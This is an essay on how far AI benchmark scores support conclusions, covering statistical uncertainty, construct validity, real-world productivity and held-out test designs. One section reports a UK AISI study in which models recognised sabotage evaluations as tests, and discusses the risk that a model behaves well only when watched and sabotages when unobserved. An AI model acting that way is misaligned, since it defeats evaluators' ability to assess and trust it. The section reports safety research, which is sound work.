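The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. The most widely used part of GPQA, the graduate-level science test, has 198 questions. If a model gets 80 per cent of them right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198), or 2.84 points, and the interval is 5.6 points either way, from 74.4 to 85.6 per cent. (Hoeffding's more cautious bound gives 9.7 points.)

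Suppose a second model scores 76 per cent on the same questions. If we treat the two results as independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 8 points. But models tend to get the same questions wrong, and a correlation of 0.5 between their results would reduce the margin to 5.8 points. That is still more than the 4 points between them, so we can't tell from this test which model is better.

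The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but in many tests they are not. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller accounted for the shared passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Intervals that are too narrow seem to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small.

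Even a correct interval applies only to a particular population of questions. Miller assumes that the questions are drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population. For HumanEval, that would have to be the programming problems the same OpenAI researchers would have written if they had continued, and for MMLU, the further questions the same students would have collected. The 5.6 points cover only further questions produced in the same way. They don't indicate how well the model would handle office work or research, because nobody drew the 198 questions from either.

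A model's score on a benchmark may not predict its score even on new questions produced in nearly the same way. The best model's accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 images had a confidence interval of about a third of a point either way, but its accuracy fell by more than 10 points on new images that Recht and colleagues collected by trying to repeat the original process.

Few benchmark makers sample at random from a defined population of tasks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 17.1 per cent used any such sampling, and 7 per cent used nothing else. About four in ten took at least some of their items from datasets chosen because they were easy to get. Only 16 per cent included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

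### Whether a test measures what its name promises

Psychologists have long had a similar problem, because they cannot observe intelligence or personality directly. They ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that its scores are good evidence about what it is meant to measure. GSM8k is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its scores come from school word problems, and an answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly.

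*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) borrows two terms from psychology for ways a score can mislead. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of the ability. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score won't predict how well the model handles large numbers. Construct irrelevance means that the score depends on something other than the ability being tested, as MMLU scores depended on practice with lettered options. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review required answers in a structured format, which is itself difficult for some models.

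Even the ability being tested may be unclear. Most of the papers defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested. "Harmlessness", for example, means different things to different people.

Researchers often check a new benchmark by comparing it with an older one for the same ability. According to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), few if any benchmarks have been validated, so the older one may be no better. The paper instead compares groups of benchmarks, using the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for similar abilities should agree with each other, and they should agree less with benchmarks for different abilities. The second requirement matters because large models do better at nearly everything, so even benchmarks for different abilities can agree. If a reasoning test agrees with a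 test of factual recall as well as it does with another reasoning test, that agreement is no evidence that it measures reasoning in particular.

### The argument against general benchmarks

The broader the ability, the harder it is to choose tasks that represent it. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argue that no benchmark can measure general ability. The title refers to a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world.

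Raji and colleagues object that researchers treat a few influential benchmarks as milestones towards flexible, general AI. GLUE, for instance, is named after general language understanding, but it consists of nine English datasets that already existed. No theory of language justifies choosing those nine, and a different nine might favour different models. Raji and colleagues think a benchmark can faithfully represent only a well-specified task. For anything broader, they prefer audits, purpose-built tests of particular behaviours, and close study of a model's errors.

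This is a convincing argument against calling a score a measure of general intelligence, but it doesn't show that the scores are useless. An arbitrary collection of tasks can still rank models well if the models that do best on it also do best elsewhere, and researchers can check whether they do. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that people use language models for too many purposes to test each one, so a more abstract score would be valuable if it were informative about many of them.

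### What each conclusion needs

Freiesleben and Zezulka set out what else must be true before a score supports a given conclusion. Their scheme adapts the theory of educational testing. Applied to the model that got 80 per cent of 198 science questions right, it looks like this:

| Conclusion | What must also be true |
|---|---|
| The model would get about 80 per cent of further questions from the same source | The questions did not influence the model, they are an i.i.d. sample, and there are enough of them |
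| It would do about as well on other science tests | Its performance holds up on related questions from other sources, and the score is informative about other ways of scoring |
| It is good at answering scientific questions in general | The test captures the essentials of that task, covers its range, and scores answers in a way that reflects success |
| A laboratory should use it | The decision reflects the laboratory's costs and benefits, is fair to different groups of people, and has no harmful wider effects |

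Each conclusion builds on the ones above it. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so weaker ones are sometimes enough. Conclusions about rankings require weaker conditions than conclusions about accuracy. For example, models ranked in the same order on other image datasets as on ImageNet, but their accuracy differed.

Claiming that a model has a hidden ability, such as understanding what other people believe, also requires a theory of that ability and of how it shows in the model's answers. Psychologists have found such theories hard to establish for people, and it isn't even clear that a theory of human thinking applies to language models.

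### How much did a matched test set tell anyone?

A train-test split strongly supports the first conclusion in the table but does little to support the others. Freiesleben and Zezulka examine the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, which had an almost ideal split. Sociologists had followed more than 4,200 American families for 15 years. Entrants used the earlier data to predict how the children were doing at 15, and the organisers scored the predictions on survey results that were not yet public.

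All 160 entries did badly. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. The matched test showed that these methods failed on these data, which doesn't mean that people's lives are unpredictable. The data had 12,942 variables but only 4,242 families to learn from. Researchers who later interviewed 40 of the children and their families also found influences that the survey had missed. One girl had better grades than predicted, apparently because of a strong social network outside her immediate family.

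Matched tests also had problems with construct validity. The ImageNet competition marked a model correct if any of its five guesses matched the label, so "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" would get full marks for a picture of a miniature schnauzer.

In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) reviewed 107 surveys of evaluation problems across machine learning. They note that many popular benchmarks don't represent real applications because they were built only to compare learning methods. Such complaints are old. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) collected 257 papers on evaluation from 1981 to 2024, and a recurring concern is that random splits give optimistic results and represent real use poorly.

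This has had serious consequences in medicine. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) cites a widely used American system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system did well in internal validation, but an outside study found that it missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases and raised alarms for 18 per cent of patients.

People who build a test separately can choose tasks that resemble the intended use, but fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. *TRUEBench* (2025) describes a test of models as office assistants, on which none of 31 models passed 70 per cent of the tasks. Scores on two conventional benchmarks explained 83 and 73 per cent of the variation in the results, so academic questions were a fair guide to this kind of work. One exception was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which ranked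 16th and 19th on two academic benchmarks, MMLU Pro and GPQA, and 9th on the office tasks.

How much a test resembles real use is partly a matter of opinion. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes judging a ranking by how well it predicts the ranking on new tasks. The weakest check is a random split of the benchmark, for which "passes are uninformative, failures are damning". *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) adds the stricter requirement that a specialised score should predict something that a general measure of capability doesn't already predict.

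### Benchmark scores and finished work

The most direct check is whether people get more done with a higher-scoring model. This is difficult to measure because keen or experienced users may adopt new models first and give them harder work. In June 2026, a US export-control order happened to remove most of this problem when it cut off all customers from Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model released three days earlier, for 19 days.

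Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5. While Fable 5 was suspended, most of their work went to Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0 per cent for Fable 5. Hua measured their merge rate, the share of their proposed code changes that became part of a project within seven days. Hua compared them with 8,908 programmers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5, so that anything affecting everyone on the same dates would cancel out.

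| Comparison | Change with the higher-scoring model | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Merge rate, with and without access to Fable 5 | +1.4 points | −1.4 to +4.3 |
| Merge rate, before and after five other upgrades | −0.9 points | −1.9 to +0.2 |
| Changes merged per week, before and after upgrades | +2.4% | −4.9% to +10.2% |

The upgrades had raised SWE-Bench Pro scores by 5 to 18 points. The programmers in that study chose when to switch, so its design is weaker, but it covers 1,208 people and gives a narrower interval.

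The merge rate had little room to rise, because even before the upgrades 94.5 per cent of changes were merged within a week. In a sample of 2,019 changes, 95 per cent were merged by the programmers who wrote them, so a merge mostly shows that the programmer was satisfied. The number of changes merged per week has no such ceiling, but its interval includes a rise of 10 per cent, which would be large enough to matter. Neither measure shows how much time people saved. The study's title therefore claims more than its data can establish. The data do show that an 11-point lead on the benchmark did not bring anything close to an 11-point rise in merged work.

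Hua suspects that programmers mostly give AI models tasks that the older model could already do. If so, the benchmark may measure a real ability that these users didn't yet need. Another possible reason is that the benchmark's scoring differs from a maintainer's judgement. Hua cites a March 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that maintainers would not merge many of the solutions that pass SWE-bench's tests.

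Other studies found gains from better models. Hua reports that contributions to open-source Python packages rose after the coding assistant GitHub Copilot got a new model in June 2022. In an experiment with assigned consulting, data-analysis and management tasks, each year of model progress cut the time people needed by about 8 per cent. Neither study contradicts the results for programmers doing their own work, because the first compared projects rather than individual programmers, and in the second the researchers chose the tasks.

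Mondal and Bhardwaj gathered 28 cases, in education, medicine, software and law, where good test results did not lead to useful systems. They were looking for failures, so their collection can't be used to estimate how often a high score misleads. But the cases do show that scoring only a model's output can miss effects on the person using it. Some programming students, for example, finished exercises faster with an AI assistant but engaged less with their own thinking, which would count as a success on a benchmark that marks only the program. Mondal and Bhardwaj would instead measure what people can do after using a system and subtract what they could do before.

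### Tests that a model can recognise

In a random split, nothing about an item shows whether it belongs to the training set or the test set. Items in a separately built test may be recognizable as test items, just as a classifier could often tell which dataset a photograph came from. This hardly matters for a test of arithmetic, but it matters for a safety test because a model might behave well only when it appears to be under test.

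The UK government's AI Security Institute ran into this problem when it tested whether models would sabotage safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models simulated jobs as research assistants in an AI company and found no confirmed sabotage. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5 per cent of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 36.3 per cent with it. For an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7 and 17.1 per cent.

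Souly and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can recognise a test: from the environment, for example when a simulated user writes implausible messages, and from the task itself. When they ran ordinary coding tasks in their simulated environment, the models could barely tell the records from those of real use. The best model picked out the simulation 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models recognised the sabotage scenarios more easily.

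It may be impossible to keep a model from recognizing a test by its task. The risks being tested for arise in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet, so a model could reasonably suspect a test however realistic the setting. Souly and colleagues point out that this would do little harm if the same tasks also came up in real use, because the model would be just as suspicious there. That would satisfy the old same-source condition, but nobody can meet it for these tasks yet. Souly and colleagues also accept that a model inclined to sabotage might wait until it was confident it wouldn't be caught, and they call their results only initial evidence.

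## Since 2021: holding out data, tasks or time periods again

Outsiders can't draw a matched test set from a company's secret training text, but researchers have found other things to hold out. Some run contests that require every entrant to use the same data or the same training method. Others keep whole kinds of task out of a model's training, or test it on material that didn't exist when its training ended. Each approach restores some of what the train-test split provided (a shared source, unseen items, a common training set), but usually loses something else.

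### Racing to a fixed validation loss

The nearest thing to MNIST in language modelling is a race to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 processors. The researcher Keller Jordan began keeping its records in 2024. Entrants may redesign the network and the training method, but they can't change the training text or the held-out text, which come from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. They must reach a validation loss of 3.28, a perplexity of about 27, and repeat the run enough times to show that the result wasn't luck.

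All three properties return. The held-out text comes from the same source as the training text, anyone can check for duplicates between the two, and everyone uses the same training text. A faster run must therefore come from a better method or better use of the hardware. The baseline run took 45 minutes, and by mid-2025 the record was under three minutes.

The model has 124 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, and some of the tricks save time only on the race's hardware. At least one invention from the race, a rule for adjusting a network's parameters called Muon, has been used in large models. Moonshot AI trained its trillion-parameter Kimi K2 with a version of it. But the race measures only loss, and its model is too small to do most of what people want from a language model.

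When the training text is the same, the kind of network may also matter less than one would expect. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained 18 small models, six of each of three designs, and gave all three designs the same text in the same order. They compared the log probabilities that the models assigned to words in new sentences. From the 80th training step onwards, the correlation between models was at least 0.93, even across designs. These were short training runs, though, and two models can agree closely on which words are likely while one still predicts clearly better.

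### A budget of 100 million words

Linzen had wanted everyone to pretrain on one corpus, about as large as what a person hears and reads. BabyLM, a yearly contest he helps organise, keeps to that scale but doesn't require everyone to use the same corpus. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) gives the limit as 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The organisers supply children's stories, film subtitles, speech addressed to children and similar text, but entrants may substitute their own, so a winner may simply have chosen better text.

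The budget also has a loophole, because entrants may let a larger language model comment on their model's writing or write text for it. The organisers count the words the larger model produces, but not the far greater number it learned from. They do forbid entrants from copying the larger model's probabilities directly.

The organisers hold back some test tasks until two weeks before the deadline. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) adds that the organisers left out new tasks that a model couldn't reasonably learn from the supplied text. This addresses the complaint that HANS tested models on a distinction that barely appeared in their training data. In 2024, models had improved with more passes over the same words, which favoured teams with more computing power, so the 2025 rules limited training to about ten passes. In 2025, computing power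 and score were not strongly linked in the two text-only tracks.

In 2025, no entry in the 100-million-word track beat the best baseline, a model built on the previous year's winning design. The baseline averaged 43.5 on a scale that combines language tests with resemblance to human learners, and the best new model averaged 39.0. In the 10-million-word track, two new models reached 42.3, against 37.4 for the best baseline. Only four participants entered the larger track and nine the smaller, so the lack of progress in the larger track may be due more to low turnout than to a limit on what is possible.

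The other half of Linzen's plan was to drop task training sets, and BabyLM hasn't done that either. Charpentier and colleagues looked into replacing fine-tuning with prompting but concluded that models trained on so little text don't reliably learn from examples in a prompt. They therefore still fine-tune every entry on training sets from GLUE and SuperGLUE.

For the 2026 round, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track in which entrants choose how to divide their 100 million words among English, Dutch and Chinese. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes a Chinese offshoot.

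### Fixing the method and varying the data

If developers compete mainly through their choice of data, a benchmark can reverse the older contest by fixing the training method and letting entrants choose the data. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) gives every entrant the same program for training a version of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with captions. Entrants select training data from a pool of 12.8 billion captioned web images or, in a second track, bring their own. The organisers then score the trained model on 38 existing image tests without fine-tuning it.

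Entries in this contest have no common training set, because the contest compares training sets, but any difference between their scores must come from the data or from chance. The organisers removed near-copies of test images from the pool (about 3 per cent of the downloaded images) and kept three further test sets secret for a year. The tests still come from different sources than the pool.

At the largest of four scales, where every model sees 12.8 billion examples including repeats, stricter selection gave better models:

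| Images kept | Number | ImageNet accuracy | Average score on all 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 62.1 |
| The 30 per cent whose captions fit best | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 65.0 |
| Those that also resemble ImageNet's training images | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 66.3 |

OpenAI's CLIP had reached 75.5 per cent on ImageNet with the same computing power and private data. The last row needs some care, because Gadre and colleagues built that set by grouping the web images by content and keeping the groups nearest to ImageNet's training examples. This is a rather pure form of training on the test task. The extra step added 2.8 points on ImageNet but only 1.3 on the average, which includes ImageNet and several variants of it. The selection did help generally, but less than the headline ImageNet figure suggests.

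*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) did the same for language models, with 53 tests and a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. Its best recipe uses a simple classifier to keep the tenth of the documents that look most like answers to instructions or popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain words. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 280 billion tokens of the resulting data scored 50.8 per cent on MMLU, compared with 37.3 per cent for the same kind of model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a rival public dataset.

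They checked whether leaked questions could explain this. When they removed the MMLU overlaps they could find and retrained a model, its score went from 51.8 to 52.7 per cent, so leaked questions are an unlikely cause. Practice at taking tests is harder to rule out, because training text that resembles answers to instructions may teach a model how to take tests as well as what to answer. Only fine-tuning the rival models equally would separate the two effects.

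The computation required limits what these contests can settle. One run at DataComp's largest scale takes about 40,000 processor-hours, and DataComp-LM's scales run from 26 to 7,300 hours on newer processors. Even the largest DataComp-LM run uses about a thirtieth of the computation that went into GPT-3. The organisers argue that small runs predict larger ones. Across ten ways of selecting data, Li and colleagues found that results from models with 400 million parameters correlated at 0.84 with results from models with 7 billion, and that the correlation rose to 0.98 for models with 3 billion. They trained nothing larger than 7 billion, and acknowledge that they couldn't adequately study how results vary from run to run. Closed frontier models can't be entered, because their developers would have to give up their own data or method.

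### Withholding whole kinds of task

Developers who fine-tune a model on many tasks can hold out some kinds of task for testing. Google researchers did this in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), which introduced a model called FLAN. They sorted 62 datasets into 12 groups, such as translation and natural language inference. To test the model on natural language inference, they fine-tuned it on instructions for other groups and left out every inference dataset, not just the test items. FLAN's zero-shot scores beat GPT-3's on 20 of 25 datasets.

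The comparison with GPT-3 doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the two models were also pretrained differently. FLAN also did much better than the same model before fine-tuning, which is stronger evidence because the pretraining was identical. This result supports the conclusion that learning to follow some kinds of instructions helped with other kinds. The experiment restored a stronger version of the unseen condition, but only for the fine-tuning stage, since the web text used in pretraining surely contained examples of every one of these tasks.

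Deciding whether two tasks are different takes judgement, and two teams decided differently in the same year. If one sentence paraphrases another, each implies the other, so practice at spotting paraphrases might well help with inference. The FLAN team therefore also excluded paraphrase datasets from training whenever it tested inference. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) held out inference too when they trained T0 for *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, but they kept the paraphrase datasets, which FLAN's standard would have excluded as too closely related.

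Neither team was wrong, since no theorem determines how different a held-out task must be from the training tasks. A strict enough standard would forbid any training that involves reading English, and a lax one would count every new dataset as a new task. Researchers have to choose a standard somewhere in between, which a random split doesn't require.

More recent developers have mostly held out benchmarks instead of kinds of task. For Tülu 3, a set of fine-tuned models from 2024, the Allen Institute for AI chose one group of benchmarks to guide development and another that it didn't look at until the models were finished. Both groups test most of the same skills. For example, IFEval checks whether a model obeys instructions like a word limit, and the team wrote a counterpart for the unseen group with different kinds of instruction. Tülu 3 and the models it was compared with did far worse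 on the counterpart. This may be partly because the new instructions are harder, but it is also consistent with developers having tuned models to IFEval's short list of instruction types.

This arrangement protects mainly against adaptive overfitting. Tülu 3 started from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data is secret, so the institute couldn't say whether that data included the unseen benchmarks. Its OLMo models are better in this respect because their pretraining text is public. However, OLMo 2's developers listed GSM8K among their held-out benchmarks, although the last stage of pretraining included GSM8K's training problems. A traditional train-test split permits this, but a reader who takes "held out" to mean that the model had never been trained on such problems would be misled.

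### Five tasks to learn from, five to be tested on

Instead of arguing over how closely existing tasks are related, one can construct the relation. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GDPevo*, built 24 groups of office tasks for AI agents, in areas such as finance, healthcare and law. Each group has five training tasks and five test tasks in the same simulated business. To make a group, their software does roughly this:

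1. It breaks a business procedure into small rules that a model can't know from general reading, such as one company's way of ranking its customers or its list of excluded ones.
2. It spreads the rules over the five training tasks, so that each task shows only some of them.
3. It combines the rules in new ways in the five test tasks. A test task might need both the ranking and the exclusion list, though no training task used the two together.

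An agent works through the training tasks and writes notes on what it has learned. A fresh copy of the agent then takes the test with those notes. An agent will fail if it merely remembers the training answers or never worked out the rules.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 50.6 per cent without training and 67.1 after studying the training tasks with their answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview rose from 43.6 to 48.8. A model that received all the rules in writing, along with the solved training tasks, scored 91.6, so the agents missed or misapplied many of the rules. In a small experiment with three groups, notes from one group made an agent slightly worse at another in five of six combinations. This suggests that the gains came from the particular rules and not from general practice at office work.

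The size of the gains is less informative than it looks, because Zhou and colleagues selected for it. They kept a group only if a trial agent scored about 40 to 60 per cent untrained, gained about 10 to 30 points from training, and stayed below 80 per cent. The trial agent ran on GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5's 15-point gain in the results was close to guaranteed, unlike the smaller gain for DeepSeek's model.

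Still, GDPevo restores much of the old train-test split. Training and test tasks come from the same source, the rules are new, and every agent learns from the same five tasks. Agents record what they learn in written notes, so even closed models can take part, which they couldn't do in a contest over pretraining data. The models' pretraining still differs. The tasks are also public now, so the rules won't stay new, although the software produced a second batch of 120 tasks in under two days.

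### Text from after the training period

A model can't have trained on an article that nobody had written yet. Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, measured what happens when the test comes from the future. They trained one model on text up to September 2017 and another on an equal amount of text that ran through 2018 and 2019, then tested both on the same 24,000 documents from those two years. Neither had seen the test documents themselves. These were the perplexities:

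| Training text | News | A larger news collection | Scientific abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes other documents from 2018–2019 | 21.1 | 18.4 | 21.4 |
| Ends in September 2017 | 22.5 | 21.3 | 23.1 |

Performance fell by up to 16 per cent, with larger drops for test documents written longer after the training period ended. A model with 60 per cent more parameters went out of date just as quickly.

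The second model makes it possible to separate staleness from chance differences between months. Some months happen to have longer documents, which raise perplexity, so a single model's monthly results would mix the two effects. Those chance differences affect both models equally, so comparing the models cancels them out. Every test with a cut-off date has the same problem, because later items are new to the model but may also be harder or about something else.

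The older model did worst on names and numbers, and its performance declined faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle. Its perplexity was about 110 on words that had recently become common, such as "Novichok". But when the researchers gave models a news article and asked questions about it, a model with training data up to the end of 2008 did exactly as well on articles from 2009 as one with data that ran a year later. Old training data hurts when an answer depends on recent facts, but perhaps not much otherwise.

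A split by date keeps test data out of training again, in a way outsiders can check. Once a company has published a model's parameters, text written afterwards cannot have been in the training data, whatever the company says about that data. Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Skywork*, used this to compare open models on Chinese text published after 1 September 2023. Their own Skywork-13B had the lowest average perplexity, 9.42, followed by Alibaba's Qwen-14B with 9.67. Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English, was far behind with 23.54, but that figure is not evidence of how well Llama 2 learns. New text makes the test fair only in that no model has seen it, and whoever picks the text still decides which model's training data it resembles.

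Loss on new text has one advantage over exam scores, because exam practice doesn't improve it. Wei and colleagues gave a half-trained model a billion tokens of exercises and solutions. Its GSM8K score rose from 6.9 to 40.7 per cent, while its loss on ordinary English web pages got worse, from 1.86 to 2.09. Anyone judging by loss alone would have called the extra training a mistake, even though it made the model more useful to a customer who wants maths problems solved.

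### Questions with a publication date

LiveCodeBench (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to programming. It collects problems from contest websites and records when each one appeared, so that a user can test a model only on problems newer than its training data. One DeepSeek model did markedly worse on LeetCode problems that appeared after about the time of the model's release. Its results on problems from other sites were fairly steady. A general rise in difficulty, or a weakness at new problems of any kind, should have lowered those results too.

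A second model can help here, as it did for Lazaridou and colleagues. Suppose an older model falls from 60 per cent on last year's problems to 45 on this year's, and a newer one, whose training covers both years, falls from 70 to 62. The newer model's 8-point drop can't be due to the cut-off, so the problems have probably become harder. If the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores equally, about 7 points of the older model's 15-point drop can be attributed to the problems being new to it. That assumption is doubtful, since harder problems usually lower weaker models' scores more.

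LiveBench (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) covers more subjects, with questions based on recent competitions, papers and news. Its makers keep replacing questions and make the tasks harder as models improve. That keeps the benchmark useful for ranking current models, but scores from different editions can't be compared. Once the questions are public, the next generation of models can train on them, so somebody has to keep writing new ones. Using recent questions also doesn't prevent models from training on older problems of the same kind.

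### ARC Prize's public and hidden tasks

The ARC tests combine public practice material with hidden tasks. In the first two versions, a model receives a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each task has its own rule, so memorising the answer to one doesn't help with another. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, had reason to worry about reuse because entrants in successive competitions had received an estimated 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks. That is far more than any worst-case guarantee for a reused test could cover.

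ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has 1,000 public training tasks and three sets of 120 test tasks. One test set is public. The ARC Prize foundation tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set, whose tasks it has to send to the companies' computers. It keeps the third set fully private and uses it only for a competition in which entrants submit their programs and the organisers run them offline. The foundation chose the three sets to be about equally hard for people, so a model that does much better on the public set has probably adapted to it. This comes close to having a matched test set, but closed frontier models are never tested on the fully private tasks, and entrants don't have to restrict training to the 1,000 public tasks.

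ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all of them and frontier models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). On ARC-AGI-2, Astra reached 95.8 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025.

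Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 are 30 points apart, more than three times the gap between Astra and Fable on the standard setup. Fable scores higher on that setup, but comparing its 79 per cent with Astra's 100 per cent on the adapted setup would suggest the opposite. The adapted result is a real achievement, and it may be the only one that matters to a customer who can use the same setup. But comparing it with Fable's score means comparing models that were tested under different conditions as well as trained on different data.
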